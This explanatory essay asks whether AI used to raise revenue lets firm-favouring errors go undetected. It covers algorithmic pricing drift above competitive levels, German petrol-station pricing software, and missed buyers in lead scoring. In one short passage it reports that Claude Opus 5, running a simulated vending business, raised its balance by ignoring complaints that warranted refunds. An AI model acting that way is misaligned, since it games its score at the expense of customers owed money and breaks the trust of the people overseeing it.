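# Do revenue-generating uses of AI change which failures firms detect and report?

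## The claim, and what counts as a hidden AI failure

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) both to raise income and to cut costs. Revenue-generating uses include setting prices in an online shop and lead scoring, which ranks potential customers by how likely they are to buy. Cost-cutting uses do existing work more cheaply or reduce what the firm pays out, as when a chatbot answers customers in place of staff or a model decides insurance claims. All these systems make mistakes, and firms rely on their own measurements and other people's complaints to find them.

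A mistake can lose a firm money or make it money. If a model prices a $100 hotel room at $80, the hotel loses $20. If it prices the room at $120 and the guest books it, the guest overpays by $20. The worry is that the hotel will track down the undercharge but never learn of the overcharge, and that AI systems used to generate revenue are especially prone to profitable errors that go unnoticed.

### The claim and its rivals

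In its strongest form, the claim is that firms that judge an AI system by revenue do not notice errors that increase revenue. Managers monitor the number the system is meant to improve, and they investigate when it falls but not when it rises. A customer who overpays because of an error often cannot tell, because they never see the price a correct model would have set. Suppose a model errs at random, too high as often as too low. If staff find and fix only the errors that lose money, then after a few years nearly all the remaining errors will favour the firm, even though nobody intended this.

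The most striking example involves an ordinary software bug rather than AI. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Revenue per user rose by more than 30%, and distinct queries per user by more than 10%, because people searched again and clicked more on advertisements, which were now more useful relative to the search results. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue their main long-term goals, so the broken version looked like a success by those measures. Kohavi and colleagues compared this to a shop raising its prices, which increases revenue at first but later drives customers to competitors. They concluded that Bing should judge its tests mainly by how often users return. Microsoft worked out what had happened, so the case shows that revenue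 can rise when a product gets worse, but not how often firms mistake this for an improvement.

An AI system behaved similarly in a simulation. Andon Labs, a testing company, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Each unpaid refund left more money in the balance, which improved the model's score.

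A rival view holds that detection and reporting depend less on what an AI system is for than on whether the firm or someone else, such as a customer, a tenant or a public payer, first bears the loss from its errors. An insurer's claims model that refuses valid claims is a cost-cutting use, yet its errors improve the insurer's figures and leave claimants unpaid. The insurer gains as much by withholding a dollar it owes as by overcharging a customer by a dollar. A pricing model that sets prices too low is a revenue-generating use, but its errors show up in the firm's own revenue. On this view, revenue-generating uses look worse only because more of their errors fall on customers.

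Sceptics doubt that there is much to explain, because revenue systems are among the most closely measured things in a firm. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, Kohavi and Thomke (2017) describe a change to Bing's advertising headlines that raised revenue so much that it set off a "too good to be true" alert within hours. Such alerts usually indicate a bug, but this increase was real, and the change was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. Bing (2013) described another test on its blog, in which extra links in advertisements raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement. Bing saw both effects because it tracked both, and it cut the number of advertisements until users were no worse off. Customers can also expose failures when they complain and leave. Australian financial firms must report certain breaches to their regulator, the Australian Securities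 and Investments Commission (ASIC), and ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024) found that complaints had revealed the breach in 28% of the reports involving financial loss to customers. That figure covers financial firms in general, and most of the reports gave staff error as the cause.

It is doubtful that this reassurance extends far beyond companies like Microsoft, whose experimentation team had more than 80 people. Kohavi and Thomke themselves found that many organisations test haphazardly or hardly at all. This kind of alert also goes off only when one version earns far more than another running beside it, so it would not detect an overcharge present in every version since launch. Leaving helps only people who can see the fault and have somewhere else to go. A searcher can recognise bad results in seconds, but a tenant has no way to look up the rent that a sound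 model would have recommended.

### Failure, detection and reporting

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. In the paper's terms, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. The paper calls an error "latent" while it is present but undetected, and a failure "unsignaled" when no checking mechanism warns of it. It also accepts that a system can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, so failures may be "subjective and disputable".

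Disputes about prices are usually over what "correct" means, because nobody has a list of the correct prices. A usable standard is to define a failure, or an error in the everyday sense, as an output that departs from what the firm intended, promised or may lawfully do.

This standard separates failures from harm that the firm intended. Suppose a landlord wants software that recommends market rents, but a bug adds 5% to each one. That is a failure because the software doesn't do what the landlord wanted. Now suppose the landlord bought the software to push rents up by 5%, and it does. The tenants pay just as much, but there is no malfunction for the landlord's staff to discover. If the law forbids the practice, the higher rent is still a failure, but only on legal grounds. If the law allows it and the landlord promised nothing different, the rent may be objectionable but isn't a failure.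 Many disputed pricing practices worked as designed, so they are better evidence of what firms choose to disclose than of what firms overlook. A failure can also become intended harm, as when a landlord finds the bug and leaves the extra 5% in place.

A failure is detected when someone inside or outside the firm recognises it as a failure. A tenant who works out that the software counted the parking space twice has detected one, but simply complaining that the rent is high doesn't count. A firm reports a failure when it tells customers, a regulator, investors or the public. If a newspaper exposes a faulty system instead, the failure has been detected but not reported. A failure can therefore stay hidden because nobody has recognised it or because the firm knows and keeps quiet, and better monitoring helps only in the first case.

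The usual term in AI policy, "incident", has a different scope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on its meaning as of July 2025. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Because this definition includes "use", a system that works exactly as its owner wished can still cause an incident. The harms that qualify are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An ordinary overcharge qualifies only if it is interpreted as harm to property.

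### From error to public record

A wrong price can go through six stages before it is on the public record. The system produces a wrong output (error). A figure, an alert or a complaint points to a problem (signal), and someone traces the cause (investigation). The firm corrects the system and perhaps compensates people (repair), then tells someone outside the firm (disclosure). Finally, a court, a journalist or a database keeps an account that others can find (public record). The order can vary, since an outsider may publish before the firm has investigated anything.

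*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) follows problems inside Microsoft from detection through triage and diagnosis to mitigation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to an incident database as a funnel, in which a case that drops out at one stage is missing from all later ones. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach a database and be judged within its scope.

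A system's purpose could matter at the first link if the system learns from revenue, because training may then reward mistakes that raise revenue. But purpose most plausibly affects the signal. Automated monitors mostly catch systems that stop or slow down. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alert when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so it would miss a wrong price returned by a successful call. In their data, from June 2020 to February 2024, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and users often found the invalid outputs. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since. The comparison also does not separate systems by commercial purpose. Purpose would have its own effect if errors in cost-cutting systems tend to create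 extra work for the firm and errors in revenue-generating systems do not. A customer who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may ring the call centre, which costs the firm money, while a guest who paid $120 for a $100 room may leave without complaining.

Investigation depends on whether anyone has a reason to follow up a hint. At workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025, participants complained that makers and deployers of AI lack incentives to worry about harm to people or to report incidents (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). They also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people aim at it, and the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful. These are the opinions of anonymous experts rather than measurements, and they apply to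 a claims model as much as to a pricing model.

From the repair stage onwards, it seems to matter little whether a firm uses AI to earn money or to save it. Correcting an overcharge lowers income and may mean refunds, but paying claims that a model wrongly refused also costs the insurer money. Disclosure invites lawsuits in either case. The few legal duties to report AI incidents, which Mengesha and colleagues call narrow and fragmented, depend on how dangerous a system is, not on whether it earns or saves money. They judge slow, diffuse harm the least likely to enter the public record. Their hypothetical example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender happens to replace it, without anyone ever having identified the pattern. Thousands of small overcharges or underpayments would leave as little trace.

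### Purpose and loss in four cases

Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which the AI's purpose and who bears the loss vary separately. Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses to resell them, lost $500 million through AI mispricing, according to *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026). The aim was revenue, and the firm bore the loss. McDonald's tested an AI system for drive-through orders and eventually shut it down; *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) mentions viral videos of its mistakes, such as adding 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that no component checked the chatbot's statements against the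 real policy, and that monitoring did not detect the failure until the harm appeared. Together with the Bing bug, these cases cover all four combinations of purpose and who bore the loss.

| | Loss falls first on the firm | Loss falls first on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue-generating use** | Zillow Offers: an AI model mispriced houses | Bing: an ordinary software bug worsened results and raised revenue |
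| **Cost-cutting use** | McDonald's: an AI system garbled drive-through orders | Air Canada: a chatbot invented a refund policy |

The column headings include the word "first" because a failure can harm both the firm and its customers. A tribunal later held Air Canada liable, and Bing would have lost users if the bug had remained. Some McDonald's customers presumably received the wrong order.

The two explanations predict different results for the right-hand column. If a model's purpose matters in itself, overcharges by pricing models should stay hidden longer than wrongful refusals by claims models, even though outsiders bear the loss in both cases. If all that matters is who bears the loss, both kinds of error should take about equally long to surface, and longer than errors that cost the firm money.

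### Why counting known failures is not enough

All four cases are public, which limits what they can show about hidden failures. If a researcher gathered every known AI failure and found few overcharges among them, that result would fit both sides of the argument. A sceptic would conclude that firms watch their revenue systems well and that these seldom go wrong, while a supporter of the claim would conclude that they go wrong and nobody notices.

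*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies a method from the economist Charles Manski that can put limits on how misleading a list of known failures might be. It gives a range for the true value, and the range widens as the unreported share grows. If 30% of known failures come from revenue-generating uses and half of all failures are unknown, the true share is between 15%, if none of the unknown failures came from revenue-generating uses, and 65%, if all of them did. With 80% unknown, the range runs from 6% to 86%. In general, if k is the share among known failures and u is the fraction of all failures that are unknown, the true share lies between k(1 − u) and k(1 − u) + u. The width of this range is u, which nobody knows, and collecting more publicised cases narrows the range only if u shrinks.

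Existing collections of AI failures reflect how they were assembled. In *RealHarm* (2025), a set of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, damage to reputation was the main harm to the deploying organisation in almost 90% of cases, and financial loss was the main harm in only two. *RealHarm* acknowledges that relying on public reports may have shaped this result, and it almost certainly did, since the cases entered the set through bad publicity. Mengesha and colleagues add that a raw count does not separate how readily people report harm, how widely they use the systems and how often each use does harm. Reported chatbot incidents may therefore rise only because people use chatbots more.

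Measuring delays instead of counting reports solves only part of this problem. In the Australian data for 2023–24, firms took more than a year to identify and start investigating the problem in 23% of reports. ASIC also looked at 14 licensed firms that had lodged few reports or none, and found that 31% of their reported breaches had taken over a year to identify, with the longest taking 12.5 years. Again, these are not AI cases. The figures also leave out breaches that no one has found yet, so they make detection look faster than it is.

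Better evidence comes from cases where the firm does not choose where to look, as when an outside auditor samples transactions at random or a court orders the release of internal records. It also comes from systems whose errors could favour either the firm or the customer. If nearly all the errors left in a billing system after several years favour the firm, something has been removing the others. That inference holds only if overcharges and undercharges were about equally common at the start, which may not be true of a model that learns from revenue.

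## How a pricing model's error can raise profit

Some pricing models lean towards overcharging before anyone has corrected them. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analyse one that ignores what competitors charge. When several firms in a market use it, their prices can drift well above the competitive level, and every firm can earn more. The firms neither communicate nor set out to raise prices together.

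In the method, called "estimate-then-optimize", a firm starts with a record of past prices and sales, perhaps from when staff set prices by hand. It fits a line to the record to estimate how many sales it loses when it raises its price. Then it calculates which price would earn the most if the line were right, charges that price, adds the resulting sales to the record and repeats the process. The line leaves out competitors' prices, either because the firm can't see them in time or because it prefers a simpler model. Baek and colleagues describe the approach as common but don't estimate how many firms use it. The fitting is ordinary linear regression, so the method is simple automation and counts as AI only loosely.

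### A worked example

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar products that cost them nothing to make. Each firm's sales are

Q = 100 − 2P + R

where P is its own price and R is its rival's. A firm that knew this formula would charge (100 + R)/4, the most profitable reply to the rival's price. If both do so, they settle at 33.3, where neither can gain by moving alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it serves here as the competitive price. Each firm sells 66.7 units and earns 2,222.

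Now suppose that neither firm takes the other's price into account. Both charged 40 last month and 44 this month, and each firm's sales fell from 60 to 56. Firm A's model attributes the loss of 4 sales entirely to A's own price rise of 4, so it estimates a slope of −1. But A's sales would have fallen to 52 if B had stayed at 40, so the true slope is −2. B's price rise sent half of those 8 lost sales back to A. A's model therefore estimates that buyers are half as sensitive to A's price as they are.

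The line through A's two months is Q = 100 − P, which makes 50 the most profitable price. B has the same record and also moves to 50. Each firm then sells the 50 units its line predicted, so checking the model's forecasts against actual sales would find nothing wrong. Each earns 2,500, 12.5% more than at the competitive price.

Prices need not move one for one. If k is the average change in the rival's price that accompanies a change of 1 in the firm's own price, the fitted slope is −2 + k. (k is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the firm's own price.) The slope is right when the rival's price moves independently, because k is then zero. Any other value of k produces an error that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. When k is 0.5 for both firms, they can settle at a price of 40 and earn 2,400 each.

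If only A makes the mistake, its profit falls:

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms estimate demand correctly | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Both firms make the error | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Only A errs, and B keeps its price | 50 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 2,778 |
| Only A errs, and B adjusts | 50 | 37.5 | 1,875 | 2,813 |

When only firm A's pricing model has the error, A loses 25% of its profit if firm B keeps its price fixed and 16% if B adjusts. The loss shows up in A's own accounts, as the losses on houses did at Zillow Offers. If both firms' models share the error, their profits don't reveal it.

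That rule has an exception for small errors. If A charges 35.7 and B responds with its best price of 33.9, A earns 2,232, slightly more than if it had estimated demand correctly, because B's price increase brings back enough of A's customers to offset the error. In this example, overcharging by A alone raises A's profit up to a price of about 38, as long as B adjusts its own price in response.

*Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) offers a theory of how a pricing error can raise profit. In its example, staff offer discounts on slow days, and an analyst who overlooks this concludes that discounts don't attract many buyers. The firm then sets its regular price too high. Its profit rises from 277 to 287 if it alone has such an analyst, because its rival raises its price too, and to 375 if both firms have one. If firms are more likely to replace an analyst when profits are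 low, they end up with analysts who underestimate price sensitivity, even though judging analysts by profit should weed out mistakes.

### How prices start to move together

In the worked example, the two firms' prices already moved together. Baek and colleagues show that this can happen without any link between the firms. Their simulated firms start by choosing random prices independently, so there is no pattern between the prices yet. The first fitted slopes are therefore correct, and each firm's first calculated price is its best reply to what its rivals charged on average. If all the firms had been charging too little, they all raise their prices. These joint increases enter the record, the fitted slopes flatten, and prices climb further. If all the firms had been charging too much, they all cut their prices, and the pattern this leaves in the record stops them before they reach the competitive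 price. Baek and colleagues prove that the common direction persists, because no firm can be the first to cross back over its own running average.

The proof requires every firm to start below its best reply to the others' average price, or every firm to start above it. In the worked example, starting averages of 25 and 28 qualify because the best replies are 32 and 31.25, so both firms raise their average prices. Averages of 30 and 40 don't qualify because the first firm goes up to 35 and the second goes down to 32.5. With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible starting points qualify, whatever the details of demand. Firms that look at each other's price lists before setting their own will often start close together, which makes the condition easier to meet. Two firms that start elsewhere still settle inside the qualifying region or on its edge, so the result also applies to them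 if they later restart from prices inside it.

How far prices rise depends on the firms' starting prices. Suppose all the firms start from the same average price, with little random variation, and run the loop for a very long time. If that average is between the competitive price and the monopoly price (the one a single owner of all the firms would choose), prices stay where they started. If it is below the competitive price, they rise to the monopoly price. In the worked example, two firms that start at 40 stay there, while two that start at 25 end up at 50, so the customers who started with the lower price end up paying more.

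Baek and colleagues' two-firm simulations use the same demand as the worked example, in different units. When both firms started at the equivalent of 33, just below the competitive price of 33.3, about a quarter of 2,500 runs stayed close to that price and the rest moved close to 50. In a version with ten firms whose starting prices fell within a shared band, the final price averaged 37.9. It ranged from 32.6 to 50 across bands, so undercharges were tiny and overcharges were sometimes large. A real system can therefore produce more overcharges than undercharges even if staff have not removed any undercharges.

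The paper also tests the loop on a more realistic market, using census data on rented homes in Boston and published estimates of how renters choose between them. It treats 801 representative rentals as separate landlords and assumes that actual rents were competitive, which implies that a monopolist would charge roughly 25% more. The simulated landlords started with rents between 80% and 130% of the actual ones and repriced 450 times. The median rent ended above the competitive level for most starting points, and the increases were smallest when landlords started near actual rents. The increases were also generally smaller when each landlord's early prices had more random variation.

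These results describe what the loop would do in a market like Boston's, not whether landlords there use it or rely too heavily on their own records. The simulated landlords also act alone, whereas the US lawsuits over RealPage's rent-setting software allege that landlords coordinated through a shared supplier.

### Whether firms keep experimenting

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) studies two sellers who each estimate demand from their own prices and sales, without accounting for the other's prices. Depending on what the sellers know and where they start, prices can settle at the competitive level, the cooperative level, or many other levels. The sellers can earn more with this wrong model than they would at the competitive price.

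Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms that set prices with a bandit algorithm, a learning method that balances trying uncertain prices against charging whichever has earned the most so far. Each firm chose among 91 prices for 2 million rounds, in a market where the competitive price was $0.40 and the monopoly price $0.80. The firms ended up charging about $0.40 when random noise hid the effect of price on profit, and about $0.80 when the effect was clear.

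Better data made the outcome worse for customers. With clear signals, the two algorithms responded the same way to the same results, so they tested the same prices at the same time. In 69% of these simulations the firms' final prices were within a cent of each other, compared with 3% of simulations with noisy signals. When Hansen and colleagues gave the firms a cruder algorithm that occasionally tried a price at random, prices stayed competitive at every noise level.

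Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that never stop experimenting. These firms make small changes around a current price, fit a line to the latest batch of results and adjust the price. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the competitive level if the firms' experiments are independent of each other or if every firm sees all its rivals' prices. If firms see only their own prices and their experiments tend to move together, prices settle above that level. If firms see only some rivals' prices, prices can fall below the competitive level, for instance when small sellers all watch one large one.

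This result is consistent with that of Baek and colleagues, whose firms experiment independently only at the beginning. After that, all the new variation in their prices comes from the models' joint moves. Light and Wang's firms add fresh independent variation in every batch, which keeps correcting the slope. The practical question is therefore how much independent price variation firms generate once their software is running.

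Light and Wang give several reasons to think that real pricing experiments often coincide. Repricing tools on Amazon frequently reset prices at night. Amazon limits how often software may contact its systems, which encourages sellers to update in batches. A shared software supplier may also send changes to many clients on one schedule, and many prices change at once during sales events such as Black Friday.

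The error may also be intermittent. Cho and Williams (2024) model two firms whose algorithms keep revising which model of the market to use, and they rule out every channel for collusion. Prices still return repeatedly to collusive levels, so a check made while prices are competitive could miss the problem.

The number of firms exposed to this error is unknown. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on best-selling products on Amazon, that only 2.4% of sellers used pricing algorithms that consider competitors' prices. We can't assume that the other sellers all make the error, because many may have set prices by hand.

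### The German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Its suppliers say it uses AI and learns from past prices and sales. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

Stations don't announce that they have adopted such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour. Two of them summarise the method in Clark and Ershov (2023). The team measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil-price shocks and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four markers shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met that test, mostly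 in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To address this, the study used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether any one of them would. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for its stations, but it is unlikely to decide whether to do so based on conditions at a single station. The study estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, with the increase occurring only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, and the increase was almost 40% compared with areas where none had.

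As in the worked example, a change paid off when all competitors made it but not when only one did. The overall figure is less certain than this pattern. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%. But it also found no change in margins where only one of two competing stations adopted, and a 38% rise where both did.

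The omitted-rival error is probably not the main cause. According to its suppliers, the software can take competitors' prices into account, and those prices are easy to obtain because German stations must report price changes in near real time. The researchers think it more likely that the algorithms learned to avoid competing. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which removes the gain from undercutting, but no more likely to match an increase. The 2021 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit slow learning.

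Another possible explanation is correlated "mistakes" of the kind that Hansen and colleagues simulated, which the draft mentions but says nobody had yet studied empirically. A further possibility is that competing stations may have followed the same software's advice, since Harrington (2024) notes that a product from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. The researchers could not see which product each station used. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise margins when competitors all use it, but weak evidence about whether anything had gone wrong in the software.

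### Whether a firm would find out

A well-designed price experiment would reveal the omitted-rival error. Suppose both firms in the worked example charge 50, and then A tosses a coin each morning to choose between 48 and 52 while B keeps its price at 50. A sells 54 units on days with the lower price and 46 on days with the higher price. Sales fall by 8 when the price rises by 4, which gives the true slope of −2. This method works because the coin toss is unrelated to B's price. An online shop could do the same by showing different prices to different customers at the same time, since B's price would be the same for both groups.

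How long this takes depends on how much sales vary from day to day. If A's daily sales have a standard deviation of 10 units, A would need about 100 days to tell a slope of −2 from a slope of −1 with reasonable confidence. Prices of 45 and 55 would shorten that to about 16 days, but managers may be reluctant to vary prices so much. A landlord who lets only a handful of flats a year might never have enough data to tell the difference.

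The firm also has to analyse the experiment separately from its earlier data. If A added the 100 coin-toss days to 500 earlier days in which both prices had moved together, with a standard deviation of 5, the fitted slope would shift only from −1 to about −1.03. The experiment also wouldn't help if B ran its own test on the same schedule. And if B matched every price change within minutes, as the German stations matched price cuts, A would again measure a slope of −1. That estimate would now be correct for as long as B kept matching, and 50 would be A's best price.

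A firm that discovers the error has an immediate reason to correct it. With B still at 50, A can cut its price to 37.5 and earn 2,813 instead of 2,500. B's profit then drops to 1,875, which gives B a reason to investigate its own model. Once both have corrected their estimates, their prices return to 33.3 and each earns 2,222, 11% less than when neither knew of the error. Hansen and colleagues remark that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". A manager who foresees B's correction might decide that the experiment isn't worth running.

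Checking the algorithm's price against a competitor's fails to catch the error for the same reason that checking profit does. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses a manager who overrides the algorithm whenever it recommends more than a competitor charges. This improves on an algorithm that ignores competition, provided the competitor's price is near the competitive level. When both firms charge 50, the manager never overrides the algorithm because its price is no higher than the competitor's.

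Lost customers are also a weak signal. In the worked example, each firm's sales fall by a quarter, from 66.7 to 50, as prices rise from 33.3 to 50. This large drop may be spread over many small price changes while profit rises. Customers gain nothing by switching to a competitor that has raised its prices too, so they buy less or go without. Over several years a new seller might enter and undercut both firms, but the simulations hold the number of firms fixed, so they can't show how soon that would happen.

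Overcharging can begin long before any of these signals appear. In the Boston simulations, rents were above the competitive level after five rounds of pricing, and most of the increase came within the first 50. Fifty rounds take seven weeks if a landlord reprices daily and more than four years if monthly. German petrol stations changed prices more than 20 times a day before a 2026 reform, according to ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), so 50 rounds would have taken them less than three days. Their margins took about a year to respond, which also suggests that a different process was involved. Correction can be slow even when firms experiment independently. Light and Wang's mathematical guarantee implies, roughly, that halving the typical pricing error takes 16 times as many rounds.

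Even a firm that found the error might not consider it a failure, because the firm wanted the most profitable price and the wrong estimate of demand raised its profit. If managers keep the price, the overcharge becomes intentional, like the extra 5% that a landlord knowingly leaves in place. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because a breach depends on communication between competitors rather than on high prices. On that reading, a firm that found the error and kept the price would often have no breach to report.

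## Lead scoring and AI selling: harms that customers cannot see

Lead scoring can affect people who never hear from the firm, whereas a customer who pays too much at least knows what they paid. The model ranks people whose details the firm already holds, perhaps because they asked for a quote, and staff who can't call them all start at the top of the ranking.

*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI system of this kind at a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars. About 1.5% of leads end in an order, and staff concentrate on the leads that the model ranks highest, for example the top 10,000 each day. The model learns from past sales and from transcripts of conversations with customers.

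### The buyers nobody called

Suppose a firm has 10,000 leads. Its lead-scoring model picks 2,000 for staff to call, and 300 buy. The sales dashboard shows a conversion rate of 15%. It has no figure for how many of the other 8,000 leads would have bought if called, which could be ten or a thousand.

A firm learns outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on, a problem researchers call selective labels. In the usual example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have turned up if released. The gap can persist when a model learns from its own choices. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant and all of them succeed, so the data contain only successes and no information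 about other applicants.

The firm can estimate how many buyers the model missed by calling a random sample of the rejected leads. If it calls 400 of the 8,000 and 10 of them (2.5%) buy, that implies about 200 missed buyers in all. Because this estimate rests on only 10 buyers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 320. The model has therefore found about 300 of 500 buyers, or 60%, with a range of roughly 48% to 79%.

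Missing 200 buyers isn't necessarily a failure. Staff would have to call 40 rejected leads to make one sale, compared with about seven on the model's list. If a call costs $20 and a sale earns $500, the firm is right not to call the rejected leads. It would be a failure if a data fault had pushed good leads to the bottom. Suppose the fault affects 1,000 leads from one region, and a tenth of them would buy. The random sample would include about 50 people from that region, five of them buyers, and only five buyers among the other 350 people. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, but the firm would see it only if someone thought to sort the sample by region.

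In this example the firm bears most of the loss, yet the error can stay hidden for years. This suggests that whether an error stays hidden doesn't depend only on who bears the loss. Zillow's losses from overpaying for houses appeared in its accounts, but a sale that never happened isn't recorded anywhere.

Real firms can see more than the firm in the example, because some people buy without a call. In Zhang's data, 44.1% of buyers came from the tenth of leads that the model ranked highest, so more than half came from lower-ranked leads. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system built on a language model and found about a quarter of buyers among the 5% of leads that the system ranked highest.

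However, these records are also biased. A lead buys partly because they were interested and partly because a salesperson spent time on them, and Zhang warns that a model trained on past sales learns a mixture of the two. The model can score well in tests by favouring people who readily answer the phone but don't much want a car. Leads that staff neglected will look like bad leads in the next round of training.

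The way SalesLoop rewards its model could add to this. Each month the system retrains on the latest sales and gives more weight to buyers the model had already ranked highly. The weight for rank is 1.0 for a buyer in first place and about 0.1 for one in 1,000th place. Zhang chose this rule to get buyers to the top of the list, but it also gives buyers the model ranked low little influence on the next version.

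### Why firms seldom call at random

Random calls reduce sales. If staff have time for only 2,000 calls, then 400 random ones replace 400 from the model's list. Even if the replaced calls came from the bottom of the list, where only 8% of people would have bought, the firm loses 32 sales and gains 10. The conversion rate on the dashboard drops from 15% to 13.9%, and salespeople who work on commission earn less. Any benefit comes later, when someone uses the results to improve the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that evaluators in practice rarely have a representative sample of the people a system is meant to cover.

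Firms are more willing to compare one ranking with another, because staff in both groups still call promising people. In Zhang and colleagues' 132-day test in one Chinese province, the new ranking produced 9.5% more conversions than the old one. SalesLoop's test lasted 160 days and involved 280 sales specialists in two provinces, with gains of 4.7% and 8.7%. These are good tests of which ranking sells more cars, but they don't measure how many buyers both rankings miss. If a data fault pushed the same region to the bottom of both lists, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

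Statistics cannot easily replace the missing calls either. Analysts often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it under-represents, but they cannot do this if staff have never called anyone from the region. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions. They suggest drawing on cases where human experts decide consistently.

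In a medical study, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts judged how patients might have recovered when treatment decisions had left the answer unknown. A sales manager could similarly read a hundred rejected leads and guess which ones would have bought. That would be much cheaper than calling them, but the manager might have the same blind spots as the staff whose past calls trained the model.

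The people on the rejected list can't report the problem either, because they don't know that the list exists or what the firm would have offered them. This hardly matters to car buyers, who can walk into a showroom. It matters more when a sales call would have brought a discount, a loan or a flat to rent, but even then people would have to learn that others got the offer before they could complain.

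### Wrong profiles at Home Depot

Firms also use what they think they know about people to choose whom to approach. Nguyen, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Data Depot*, examined the customer profiles of Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain. Ten customers in four states used their privacy rights to request the information the company held on them, then told the researchers what was wrong with it.

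Six of the ten profiles included a guess at the customer's occupation. Four of those customers said the guess was completely wrong, and the other two said partly wrong. One profile listed a man in a household of four as a woman in a household of seven, and another listed a college student with one roommate as a middle-aged renter with children. A third listed an unmarried person as "extremely likely" to be married.

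Ten people are too few to establish an error rate. Even if the six had been a random sample, four completely wrong guesses would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. They weren't a random sample. Northeastern University's *Retailers collect data on their customers* identifies the man with the wrong household as Christo Wilson, a professor in the same college as one of the researchers. It is also unclear whether AI made the guesses. Home Depot says its demographic data and inferences come from outside suppliers, which it doesn't name, and the errors could have come from mixing up the records of people who share a device.

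Home Depot told Northeastern University that it doesn't use inferences or socioeconomic data to provide discounts, though it might use them to personalise its website and emails. It also said customers can ask it to correct or delete their information. Nguyen and colleagues list harms that earlier research has linked to inaccurate profiles, such as worse offers of credit or insurance, but they don't accuse Home Depot of harmful uses. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, pointed out that a correction may come too late if a retailer has already sold the inaccurate data.

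If the company's account is right, most of these errors probably lead to an email about the wrong product, which the customer deletes. The company may lose a sale without knowing it. According to the profiles, many of the data categories are also sold to advertising partners and marketing companies, and a firm that sells a guess gets paid whether or not the guess is right. An advertiser that buys a wrong guess wastes some money but can't easily trace the waste to a particular profile. The ten customers found the errors only because the law let them ask for their data.

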